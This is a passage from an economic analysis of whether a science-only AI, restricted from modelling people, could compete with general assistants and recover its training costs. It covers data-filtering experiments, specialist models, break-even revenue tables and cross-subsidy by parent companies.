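Applying these shares to the earlier estimates of Anthropic's software income gives about $2 billion to $6 billion over the nine months under reading (a), $5 billion to $17 billion under (b), and $9 billion to $23 billion under (c), including the small amount assumed for science and engineering. Income under (a) and (b) would probably be lower than these estimates, because customers who have to write their own specifications will pay less for the code.

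## Testing whether a restricted model can match general assistants at science

A customer with a precise specification can give it to a general assistant as easily as to a science-only AI, so the developer of the science-only AI has to offer better science or a lower price to win the sale. The market is hard to enter because the makers of general assistants now sell tools to laboratories, publish mathematical results for free and give some scientists free access.

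### What the large developers offer scientists

Anthropic's main product for researchers is an app that runs on its general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) says the app brings together the software that researchers use most and produces work that others can audit. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils Claude Science for scientific research* (2026) says it includes more than 60 scientific databases and can display protein structures in three dimensions. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab*, published at the launch, gives one user's account of its speed. An epidemiologist said an analysis of brain tumours took about a tenth of the usual time, and that his group confirmed the results by hand.

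Google sells AlphaEvolve through its cloud service and has developed an "AI co-scientist", a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies.

Academics may pay very little for scientific AI. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes 10,000 free or discounted places for a year. A science-only developer could still charge drug and chip companies, but it would struggle to sell to universities, where many industrial scientists learn which tools to use.

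A restricted model might compete on reliability. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports interviews in which 91% of scientists wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier. These scientists presumably worry more about wrong answers than about manipulation, so a developer would have to show that leaving out models of people makes an AI more accurate, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

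### What general models have done in mathematics

Mathematics should be one of the best subjects for a science-only AI, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. General models are already very good at it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems.

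On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. OpenAI has not named the model, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI specialised it for mathematics.

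Much of the checking remains to be done:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).
- About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but worries about the proofs without one.
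- OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that claims about solving problems with a single agent are unverified until others can replicate them.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone has typed in, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they did not match. The team's leader thinks the code does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

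A science-only AI that wrote all its proofs in Lean would avoid many of these errors, and customers might pay for that in work such as verifying chips. But theorems would be hard to sell against competitors who do mathematics partly for publicity and give away hundreds of results at a time. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes such results as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

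General models also benefit from reading other people's work. OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This suggests that access to the literature helped Astra solve the problems. A science-only AI under reading (a) would have to do without most of that literature.

### What leaving data out costs

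Experiments that remove a subject from a model's training data give some idea of what the restriction would cost. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used harmless questions on related topics to measure what the models knew. Their method had four steps:

1. They used an existing AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers.
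2. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms, which flagged about 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training.
3. In the strictest version they removed every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier rescued harmless documents in the last stage of training.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with a model trained on everything.

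The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, and showed no apparent loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading. Their ignorance was also fairly durable when O'Brien and colleagues tried to reverse it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods did.

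The classifier read only the flagged documents and used about 0.8% as much computing as the training. If it had read everything, it would have used roughly 10%, assuming documents of equal length. The percentage would be smaller for larger models, because the classifier would stay the same size. For a science-only AI, then, the main drawback of filtering would be the lost data.

That loss could be far greater if the filter removes information about how people think than if it removes dangerous biology. A virology filter can leave more than nine tenths of the documents untouched because they never mention the subject. But novels, emails, news stories, forum posts and many scientific papers all show how people think, so a strict filter might leave mostly tables, equations and computer-generated text.

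O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A system can learn to model people from almost any writing, so this skill is probably more like a general tendency than a precise fact. If so, the success of *Deep Ignorance* is weak evidence that filtering would work for a science-only AI.

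Their other tests raise two more problems. First, the filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A science-only AI might likewise learn about people from its customers' files. Second, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. This did not teach them the filtered material, presumably because few such articles cover dangerous virology. But many describe people, so the same fine-tuning could start to undo a filter meant to keep an AI from modeling people.

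They also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic. This is close to reading (b), in which the developer removes the ability to model people after training. Circuit breaking stopped models from using passages in the prompt, but the fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid it. A developer might have to forbid customers from fine-tuning the model at all, even though many laboratories would want to fine-tune it.

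Even the finding that filtering did no other harm may not hold for larger models. The models tested were small and weaker than other public models of their size, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. Losing a tenth of the data might matter more for a system that has to plan a research project.

### The experiment nobody has published

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes a large language model's ability to model people and measures the effect on how well it does science. Researchers have mostly tried to understand or strengthen "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. Two of their papers are indirectly relevant.

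*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with similar models without that training, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models generally did no better at theory of mind. Training a model to reason at length therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at understanding people, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to separate the two abilities. But all these models had learned from human text, so the comparison can't show whether a model could learn to reason without it.

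*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can reliably improve theory of mind if the training questions can't be solved with shortcuts. Removing theory of mind therefore looks less secure, because someone who obtained a science-only AI might be able to train it back in.

A research group could run a first experiment at modest cost by training two small models with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary data and the other on data with as little as possible about people. It would then test both on science and on predicting human behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips to filter their data. But small models are poor at both research and psychology, so the result might not hold for a leading model.

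### Specialists that learned from human text

Most domain-trained language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are weak evidence of how well a science-only AI would perform. But their record does show how hard it is for a specialized model to keep outperforming general ones.

In 2022 Meta trained Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, on scientific papers, reference works and databases. It solved 20.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a general Google model more than four times its size. Careful choice of data helped, but Google had already reached 33.6% that year with Minerva, a version of PaLM given further training on technical text. Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing but false science.

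Bloomberg, a financial data company with decades of its own documents, trained BloombergGPT in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues found in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4, a general model, did much better than BloombergGPT at answering questions about figures in company reports.

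Theorem proving, one of the two early successes that Hubinger cited for STEM AI, has followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a dedicated Lean prover that solved some school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By July 2025, a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems within the time limit and without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad.

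Specialised models still do well at some tasks. In September 2026 Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, led Lean's public ranking for difficult formal proofs, with 264 problems solved. Cadence also claims an advantage for its chip-design models. But the ranking doesn't show how Axiom trained its system, and either company may have started from a general model, as Google did with Minerva. These successes therefore suggest that specialising a model is worthwhile, but not that a model can succeed without training on human text.

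### Specialists that hardly used it

Protein folding, Hubinger's other example, had the opposite result. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, along with databases of protein sequences. The sequences help predict structure because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as the protein evolves. A model can learn from both kinds of data without being trained on text about biology.

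DeepMind went further with AlphaGeometry in 2024, because a computer could generate all the training data. A program drew random geometric figures, deduced facts about them and turned the results into about 100 million training examples. AlphaGeometry combined a language model trained on these examples with a program that makes logical deductions. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with ten for the best earlier method.

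The same approach works in other sciences. GNoME learned from physics calculations, including those that checked its own predictions. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from trillions of letters of DNA. For safety, its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model was poor at predicting the effects of changes to such viruses. This restriction resembles a ban on data about people, but it was easy to apply because a genome database labels each virus.

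All four systems do a narrow task with plentiful data, and researchers can check the answers by experiment or calculation. AlphaFold takes a sequence and returns a structure, and its users decide which proteins matter. A biologist who asks why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug has a much harder job, because she has to find out what others have tried, judge which results to believe and choose an experiment. Most of the information she needs is in papers, and no database gives the right answer.

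Training is harder when a task has no such answer. In an interview with Scientific American about the olympiad result, an OpenAI researcher expected future tasks to be more loosely specified and harder to judge. Even proofs can be hard to check. OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the correctness of these attempts is hard to establish without expert review. If experts supply the reward, training can also teach the model what experts like, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent.

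A developer could try to remove the people from scientific papers by having another model turn each paper into a list of methods and measurements. This would preserve a lot of knowledge, but rewriting text at scale can have surprising effects. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on biology papers that an AI had deliberately filled with errors, and the models often did better, not worse, on questions about dangerous biology. A rewritten paper might also teach a model more about the people who wrote it than the developer intended.

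### Where a science-only AI could lead

The last column of the table is a judgement based on these examples. It assumes the developer keeps nearly all text about people out of training.

| Work | What the AI could learn from | Who or what checks the answer | Likely position against general assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures and crystal energies | Measurements and simulations | Experiments and physics calculations | Ahead |
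| Formal proofs | Computer-generated proofs | A proof checker | Ahead in narrow areas, behind elsewhere |
| Improving numerical code or chip layouts | Speed, accuracy and power measurements | The same measurements | Close, if it can learn to program well |
| Analysing a laboratory's data | Simulated experiments | Partly statistics, partly scientists | Behind |
| Reviewing papers and choosing what to study | Very little | Scientists, often years later | Far behind |

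A science-only AI would probably trail general assistants most in work that requires conversation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. A mathematician can give a chat model a half-formed idea and correct it as they go. A system that cannot guess what the mathematician means would need a more exact question, and working out that question may take most of the effort.

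Even where a specialist model performs better, its developer may not become a laboratory's main supplier, because a general assistant can run a structure predictor or a proof checker and explain the result. In October 2025, Anthropic connected its life sciences product to laboratory software such as Benchling and to PubMed, a database of medical papers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A laboratory that uses such an assistant can add a better specialist tool for one step and keep the assistant for everything else. The specialist's developer would then earn a fee only for that step.

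## Setting income against the cost of training

A developer whose model does one step of a laboratory's work earns a fee for that step, and those fees have to pay for training. The cost of training depends on the kind of model. A program that predicts protein structures can cost about as much to train as a small company spends in a year. By one press estimate, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. A science-only developer that wanted to match that spending would need about $18 billion of revenue a year, not counting staff pay. It could earn that much only by doing a large part of the world's commercial programming.

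### Why one model for many markets is cheaper

Economists say there are economies of scope when one firm can supply two products for less than two separate firms could. Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of Scope*, trace this to inputs that several products can share. If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the cost of supplying amounts *a* and *b* of two products, the condition is

*C*(*a*, *b*) < *C*(*a*, 0) + *C*(0, *b*).

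In AI, the shared input is the trained model. A company that sells to both laboratories and call centres trains it once, while two specialised companies would each have to train their own.

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) describes technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, that have uses in many industries, keep improving, and encourage their users to invent things too. Each industry that buys such a technology gives its maker more reason to improve it, and the improvements help the other industries. A chemist who uses Claude therefore benefits from what banks and retailers spend on it. A science-only AI would have fewer kinds of customer to pay for improvements.

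The saving is limited to research that the markets share. A science-only developer could skip work on tone of voice, for example. But Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's research a science-only developer could do without.

### The break-even formula

The revenue a developer needs in a year is

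*R* = *F* / *m*.

*F* is one year's fixed training cost. *m* is the share of each dollar of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the computing that answers paying customers' requests and the cost of selling, which includes marketing and resellers' fees. If *F* is $2 billion and *m* is 50 cents in the dollar, the developer needs $4 billion in revenue that year to cover training.

This applies the training-cost test to a single year instead of a system's whole commercial life. A year is a sensible period because models go out of date so quickly that a developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

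When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a selling cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, so an estimate that ignored the fees would be much too optimistic.

### What the leading developers spend

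Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The $2 billion training bill in the earlier examples equals about two months of that spending.

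Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier the figures were 12 cents and 2 cents, so a new developer should not count on 66 cents from the start. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage held down its serving costs.

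Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion of computing came from short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than the company's multi-year ones.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI, and the available figures are older. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $4.3 billion. The research and development figure includes more than computing, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But it suggests that a science-only developer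 could not avoid costs of this size just by copying OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

### How much revenue a leading system needs

At the pace of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing for research, training and internal use comes to about $11.9 billion a year. At 66 cents in the dollar, paying for it takes

$11.9 billion / 0.66 ≈ $18 billion of revenue.

This is more than a third of the roughly $50 billion that the world spends each year on technical software. If science and engineering outside software made up 5% of Anthropic's revenue, as assumed earlier, they would have brought in about $1.6 billion a year at the first-half pace, or 9% of what is needed.

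The $18 billion also leaves out salaries. Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left in the first half after the costs of serving and selling, but it still made an operating loss of $693 million. Its other costs were therefore about $11.4 billion, nearly twice the estimate for research computing. A developer with the same costs would need about $35 billion of revenue a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's adjusted profit for the half-year at $1.62 billion. Without the costs that this measure excludes, such as pay in shares, the revenue needed falls to about $28 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. A science-only company could probably manage with fewer, so it might need between $18 billion and $28 billion a year.

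Keeping up would cost more each year. If the same two thirds of computing went to research in the third quarter, research would cost about $26 billion a year, and the developer would need $40 billion of revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the year to September 2027. Two thirds of that is $47 billion, and covering it would take about $71 billion of revenue. This projection is rough because Anthropic may use a larger share of the new capacity to serve customers.

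Developers also have to promise much of this money before they know what they will sell. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tully calculates that it cannot cancel 70%, by value, of seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending, according to Understanding AI. A supplier would probably want strong evidence of demand before signing a similar contract with a company that sold only to scientists and engineers.

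### Varying the cost, the margin and the share of software

The table gives the yearly revenue needed at different costs and margins. The right-hand column is a lower limit, since it includes no spending on marketing or partners.

| Yearly fixed cost | 50 cents left per dollar | 66 cents left | 85 cents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8 billion (Synopsys's research budget) | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
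| $5.9 billion (half Anthropic's first-half pace) | $11.9 billion | $9.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| $11.9 billion (Anthropic's first-half pace) | $23.7 billion | $18.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| $26 billion (third-quarter pace) | $52 billion | $40 billion | $31 billion |
| $47 billion (projection for the year to September 2027) | $94 billion | $71 billion | $55 billion |

A price war could easily push a developer into the left-hand column. If prices halve and serving costs stay the same, serving takes about 29 cents of each dollar instead of 15, and the developer keeps about 51 cents instead of 66. It then needs $23 billion of revenue instead of $18 billion, and has to do about 2.6 times as much work to earn it. Prices are already under some pressure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's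 revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

The amount of software work matters even more than the margin. To pay for the same research computing in the first half of 2026, a developer would have needed revenue equal to 55% of Anthropic's. The next table shows what percentage of the cost of that computing the income would have covered, so 100% means breaking even before salaries. It uses the earlier estimates of how much programming each reading of the restriction allows, plus the 5% for science and engineering.

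| | Share of Anthropic's revenue kept | Same cost, 66 cents left | Same cost, 50 cents left | Half the cost, 66 cents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 5% | 9% | 7% | 18% |
| (a) No data about people | 6–19% | 11–35% | 9–26% | 23–70% |
| (b) Ability to model people removed | 15–50% | 27–91% | 21–69% | 55–182% |
| (c) General model, restricted sales | 28–70% | 52–126% | 39–95% | 103–252% |

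A developer that followed reading (a) would not break even in any of these cases. Under reading (b), it could break even only if it spent much less on research than Anthropic and people could specify a good deal of commercial software for it. Reading (c) does best financially because the model can do more of the work, but it gives the least safety.

Even these results are generous, because they assume that the developer wins every technical customer Anthropic has. If it won half of them, all the percentages would halve. The results also assume that the developer could cut research spending in half without losing customers to better models.

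Economies of scope make it still harder for a science-only developer to win those customers. Suppose a general assistant earns $18 billion from technical work and $18 billion from human-facing work, has Anthropic's margins, and spends a fixed $11.9 billion on research computing. It could cut all its prices by about 40% and still pay for that computing, even if customers bought no more than before. At those prices, a science-only developer with the same fixed cost and the same volume of technical work would cover only half of its research computing.

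### Counting only the final training run

Some estimates of the cost of powerful AI are far lower because they count only the final training run, which produces the finished model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a well-known example. Training the model took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. If 66 cents of each dollar of revenue went toward that cost, $8.5 million of revenue would cover it. But the report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

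Final runs for leading models cost more, but still much less than the research around them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million. It found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $1 billion run would be only about 8% of the $11.9 billion, and an analyst who counted only that run would put the revenue needed at $1.5 billion instead of $18 billion. Epoch AI also found that final runs of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

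A science-only developer may not need to repeat every failed experiment, because it can read what others have published. Part of Anthropic's $5.93 billion also pays for its own staff to use Claude or for research on models it has not yet released. Both are good reasons to include lower costs in the tables. But published methods alone can't produce a model that is ahead of everyone else's, and a developer that has to beat general assistants at science will need many experiments of its own.

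### Treating run rate as revenue

The opposite mistake is to overstate income by treating run rate as money already earned. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion. If 66 cents of each dollar was available for research and other fixed costs, the run rate suggests a total of $43 billion, but the actual total was about $23 billion at most.

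Run rate can still be a reasonable forecast, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $68 billion at a yearly rate, was in line with that $65 billion. But it has to be compared with costs from the same period. Anthropic's computing costs rose from a yearly rate of $17.9 billion in the first half to $39.6 billion in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss.

### A cheap specialised model

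A developer that does not try to match the leading models has much lower training costs to recover. Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that they trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At $1 per core per hour, roughly Google's list price at the time, one such run would cost about $34,000. This figure again covers only the final run and leaves out years of work by DeepMind's researchers.

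Suppose a small company spends $30 million a year on staff, data and computing to build models of this kind. If 66 cents of each dollar of revenue is left to cover that spending, the company needs about $45 million of revenue to break even. At the same rate, Schrödinger's 2024 software sales of $180 million would cover the $30 million almost four times over, although Schrödinger spends far more on research. Insilico's software sales, at their pace in the first half of 2026, would cover only about 12% of it. Low training costs make a profit possible but don't bring in customers. Costs rise sharply if the company has to run a laboratory to produce its own data, as Recursion does.

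A model that learns from protein structures, crystals or DNA can satisfy reading (a). It can earn back the cost of its own training, but it still fails the training-cost test because its scale is far below that of the leading models.

Between these extremes, a developer with a research budget like Synopsys's $2.8 billion would need $4.2 billion of revenue if 66 cents of each dollar went to research. That is about 8% of the technical software market, which an established software company might manage. But it would be spending at about a quarter of Anthropic's first-half rate, so its model would need to specialize in something customers value highly.

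### A restricted model built on open weights

A developer can avoid most of the training cost by starting from an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download already trained. If adapting the model for science, removing its ability to model people and testing the result costs $60 million a year, including staff, a developer that keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue needs $91 million of revenue. It may well keep less, because other companies can offer the original model for little more than the cost of running it. At 40 cents, the developer needs $150 million, which is still less than Schrödinger's software sales.

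Starting from an existing open-weight model looks like the cheapest way to build a capable science-only AI, because the model's maker has already paid to train it. If the maker stops releasing new versions, the developer has to pay the full cost of training itself or fall behind. Grandhi writes that open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading closed ones. That gives the developer a better starting point, but it also lowers the price the developer can charge.

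A model built this way cannot satisfy reading (a) if the original model learned from human text, as DeepSeek-V3 did. It satisfies reading (c) if the developer sells it only for technical work. It satisfies reading (b) only if the removal works and lasts. The circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested did not meet that condition. Even if a better method did, anyone who wanted the removed abilities could still download the original model.

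## Paying for a science-only system out of a general assistant's profits

A company that already sells a general assistant could use its chips, staff and trained models to develop a science-only AI without expecting the new system to earn back its costs. Economists call it cross-subsidy when a company pays for one product out of another's profits. Alphabet has supported DeepMind in much this way since Google bought it in 2014. A cross-subsidy could probably pay for a modest science-only AI, but not for one on the scale of the leading models.

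### When a parent company would keep paying

The yearly subsidy is *O* − *Y*, where *O* is the profit the parent company gives up each year by putting computing power and staff into the restricted system, and *Y* is what that system earns after selling costs. The parent will keep paying only if the subsidy is no larger than the other benefits it gets from the system plus whatever its managers or owners are willing to give up for safety or science.

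Those other benefits can be large. AlphaFold brought DeepMind a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, which must help with recruiting, and a parent company can also use its scientists' patents. If a science-only AI saved Anthropic 0.7% of its computing, as AlphaEvolve did for Google's data centres, that would be worth about $280 million a year at the third-quarter rate.

Few developers have profit to spare. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Even excluding non-cash costs, it lost about $8 billion.

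Anthropic is in a better position. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, which comes to about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year. But that measure leaves out pay in shares, and by standard accounting Anthropic made a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash before it sold shares to the public. That money came from investors, not profits, and Anthropic has about $70 billion of commitments to meet within a year.

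### The opportunity cost of a chip

Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. If so, each chip it gives to a science-only AI costs it the sales that chip would have brought in, as well as the chip's price. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

Suppose a company with Anthropic's finances sets aside computing that costs $1 billion a year for a science-only AI. If each dollar of that computing would have produced $2.08 of sales, the company loses $2.08 billion of sales. It saves about 19 cents per dollar of lost sales on marketing and partners' fees, so its profit falls by roughly $1.7 billion. If the science-only AI brings in $300 million after selling costs, the subsidy is $1.4 billion. If the AI also saves the company $280 million on its own computing, the owners still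 give up about $1.1 billion, or 11% of adjusted profit.

However, $2.08 is an average over all of Anthropic's computing, most of which goes to research and training rather than to serving customers. The loss depends on what the chips would otherwise have done.

| Other use of $1 billion of computing | Sales lost | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's average mix, second quarter of 2026 | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
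| The company's average mix, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Serving paying customers, first half of 2026 | $6.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Any use, if the company can rent replacements at twice the price | None | $2 billion |

The third-quarter row uses the $1.70 per dollar in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). The $5.5 billion is probably too high, because a company short of chips would turn away its least profitable customers first. It could also rent more chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, though at higher prices. The doubling in the last row is an assumption. If the company took the chips from research instead, it would lose no sales at first, but its next general assistant might be late or worse than its rivals'.

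A system on the scale of the leading models would cost far more. Matching Anthropic's first-half research computing, at $11.9 billion a year, would reduce profit by about $20 billion at $2.08 per dollar, twice Anthropic's adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate. The parent could avoid most of this cost by adapting a model it has already trained. But that model would have learned from human text, and reading (a) allows no data about people.

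The opportunity cost also changes quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic made only 40 cents in sales per dollar of computing, so setting aside $1 billion of computing for science would have cost it about $400 million in sales. Developers order chips well in advance, and Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. Science would be cheap to support at such a time, but a project that got only spare chips could lose them as soon as demand rose, perhaps halfway through a long training run.

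### How Alphabet has paid for DeepMind and Isomorphic

DeepMind lost money for years. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019. It made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020, while selling only to other Google companies. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives a profit of £174 million on revenue of £1.325 billion (about $1.7 billion), all of it paid by other companies in the group for research. Google had promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least another twelve months.

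DeepMind's profit is poor evidence of what its research would earn on the open market, because its only customers belong to the same corporate group. Similarly, OpenAI repays its British subsidiary's costs and adds a margin, so the subsidiary made £31.7 million before tax in 2025 even though the group as a whole lost billions.

Alphabet can easily afford DeepMind's $1.7 billion bill. Its latest quarterly revenue was $127.6 billion, according to Wraight's *GOOGL Stock Drops 10% Overnight* (2026), so it takes in enough to cover the bill in little more than a day. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, much of it next to search results. Its Irish subsidiary alone had turnover of €95.1 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). Alphabet shows that a very profitable advertising business can support research for a long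 time, but it is still unknown whether a general assistant can do the same.

The £1.325 billion also pays for much more than science, since DeepMind develops Gemini. DeepMind's mission in its 2021 *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". By 2024 the mission was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and improve billions of lives, with no mention of science.

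Management has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Google*, an article on the Greek news site insider.gr. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the AI unit and the development of Gemini 4. A later insider.gr article, citing the Financial Times, reports that the changes were meant to turn a culture of scientific research into a product business. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that demand for Gemini from programmers and businesses is straining supply. DeepMind's scientists are therefore probably competing with paying customers for chips.

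Alphabet has paid for Isomorphic Labs differently. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), Alphabet formed the company out of DeepMind in 2021 to make money from AlphaFold. Alphabet was its main funder until March 2025, when the investment firm Thrive Capital led a $600 million round that Isomorphic Labs (2025) called its first external funding. Thrive also led the $2.1 billion round in May 2026. Alphabet took part again, alongside its investment arms GV and CapitalG and state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

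These investors bought shares, so Isomorphic does not have to repay them if its drugs fail, but Alphabet will have to share any profits with them. This works for drug design because one successful drug can earn billions. A system that did mathematics or basic physics would find it harder to attract such investors, and they would have little reason to accept a ban on modelling people if the ban reduced their returns.

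### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

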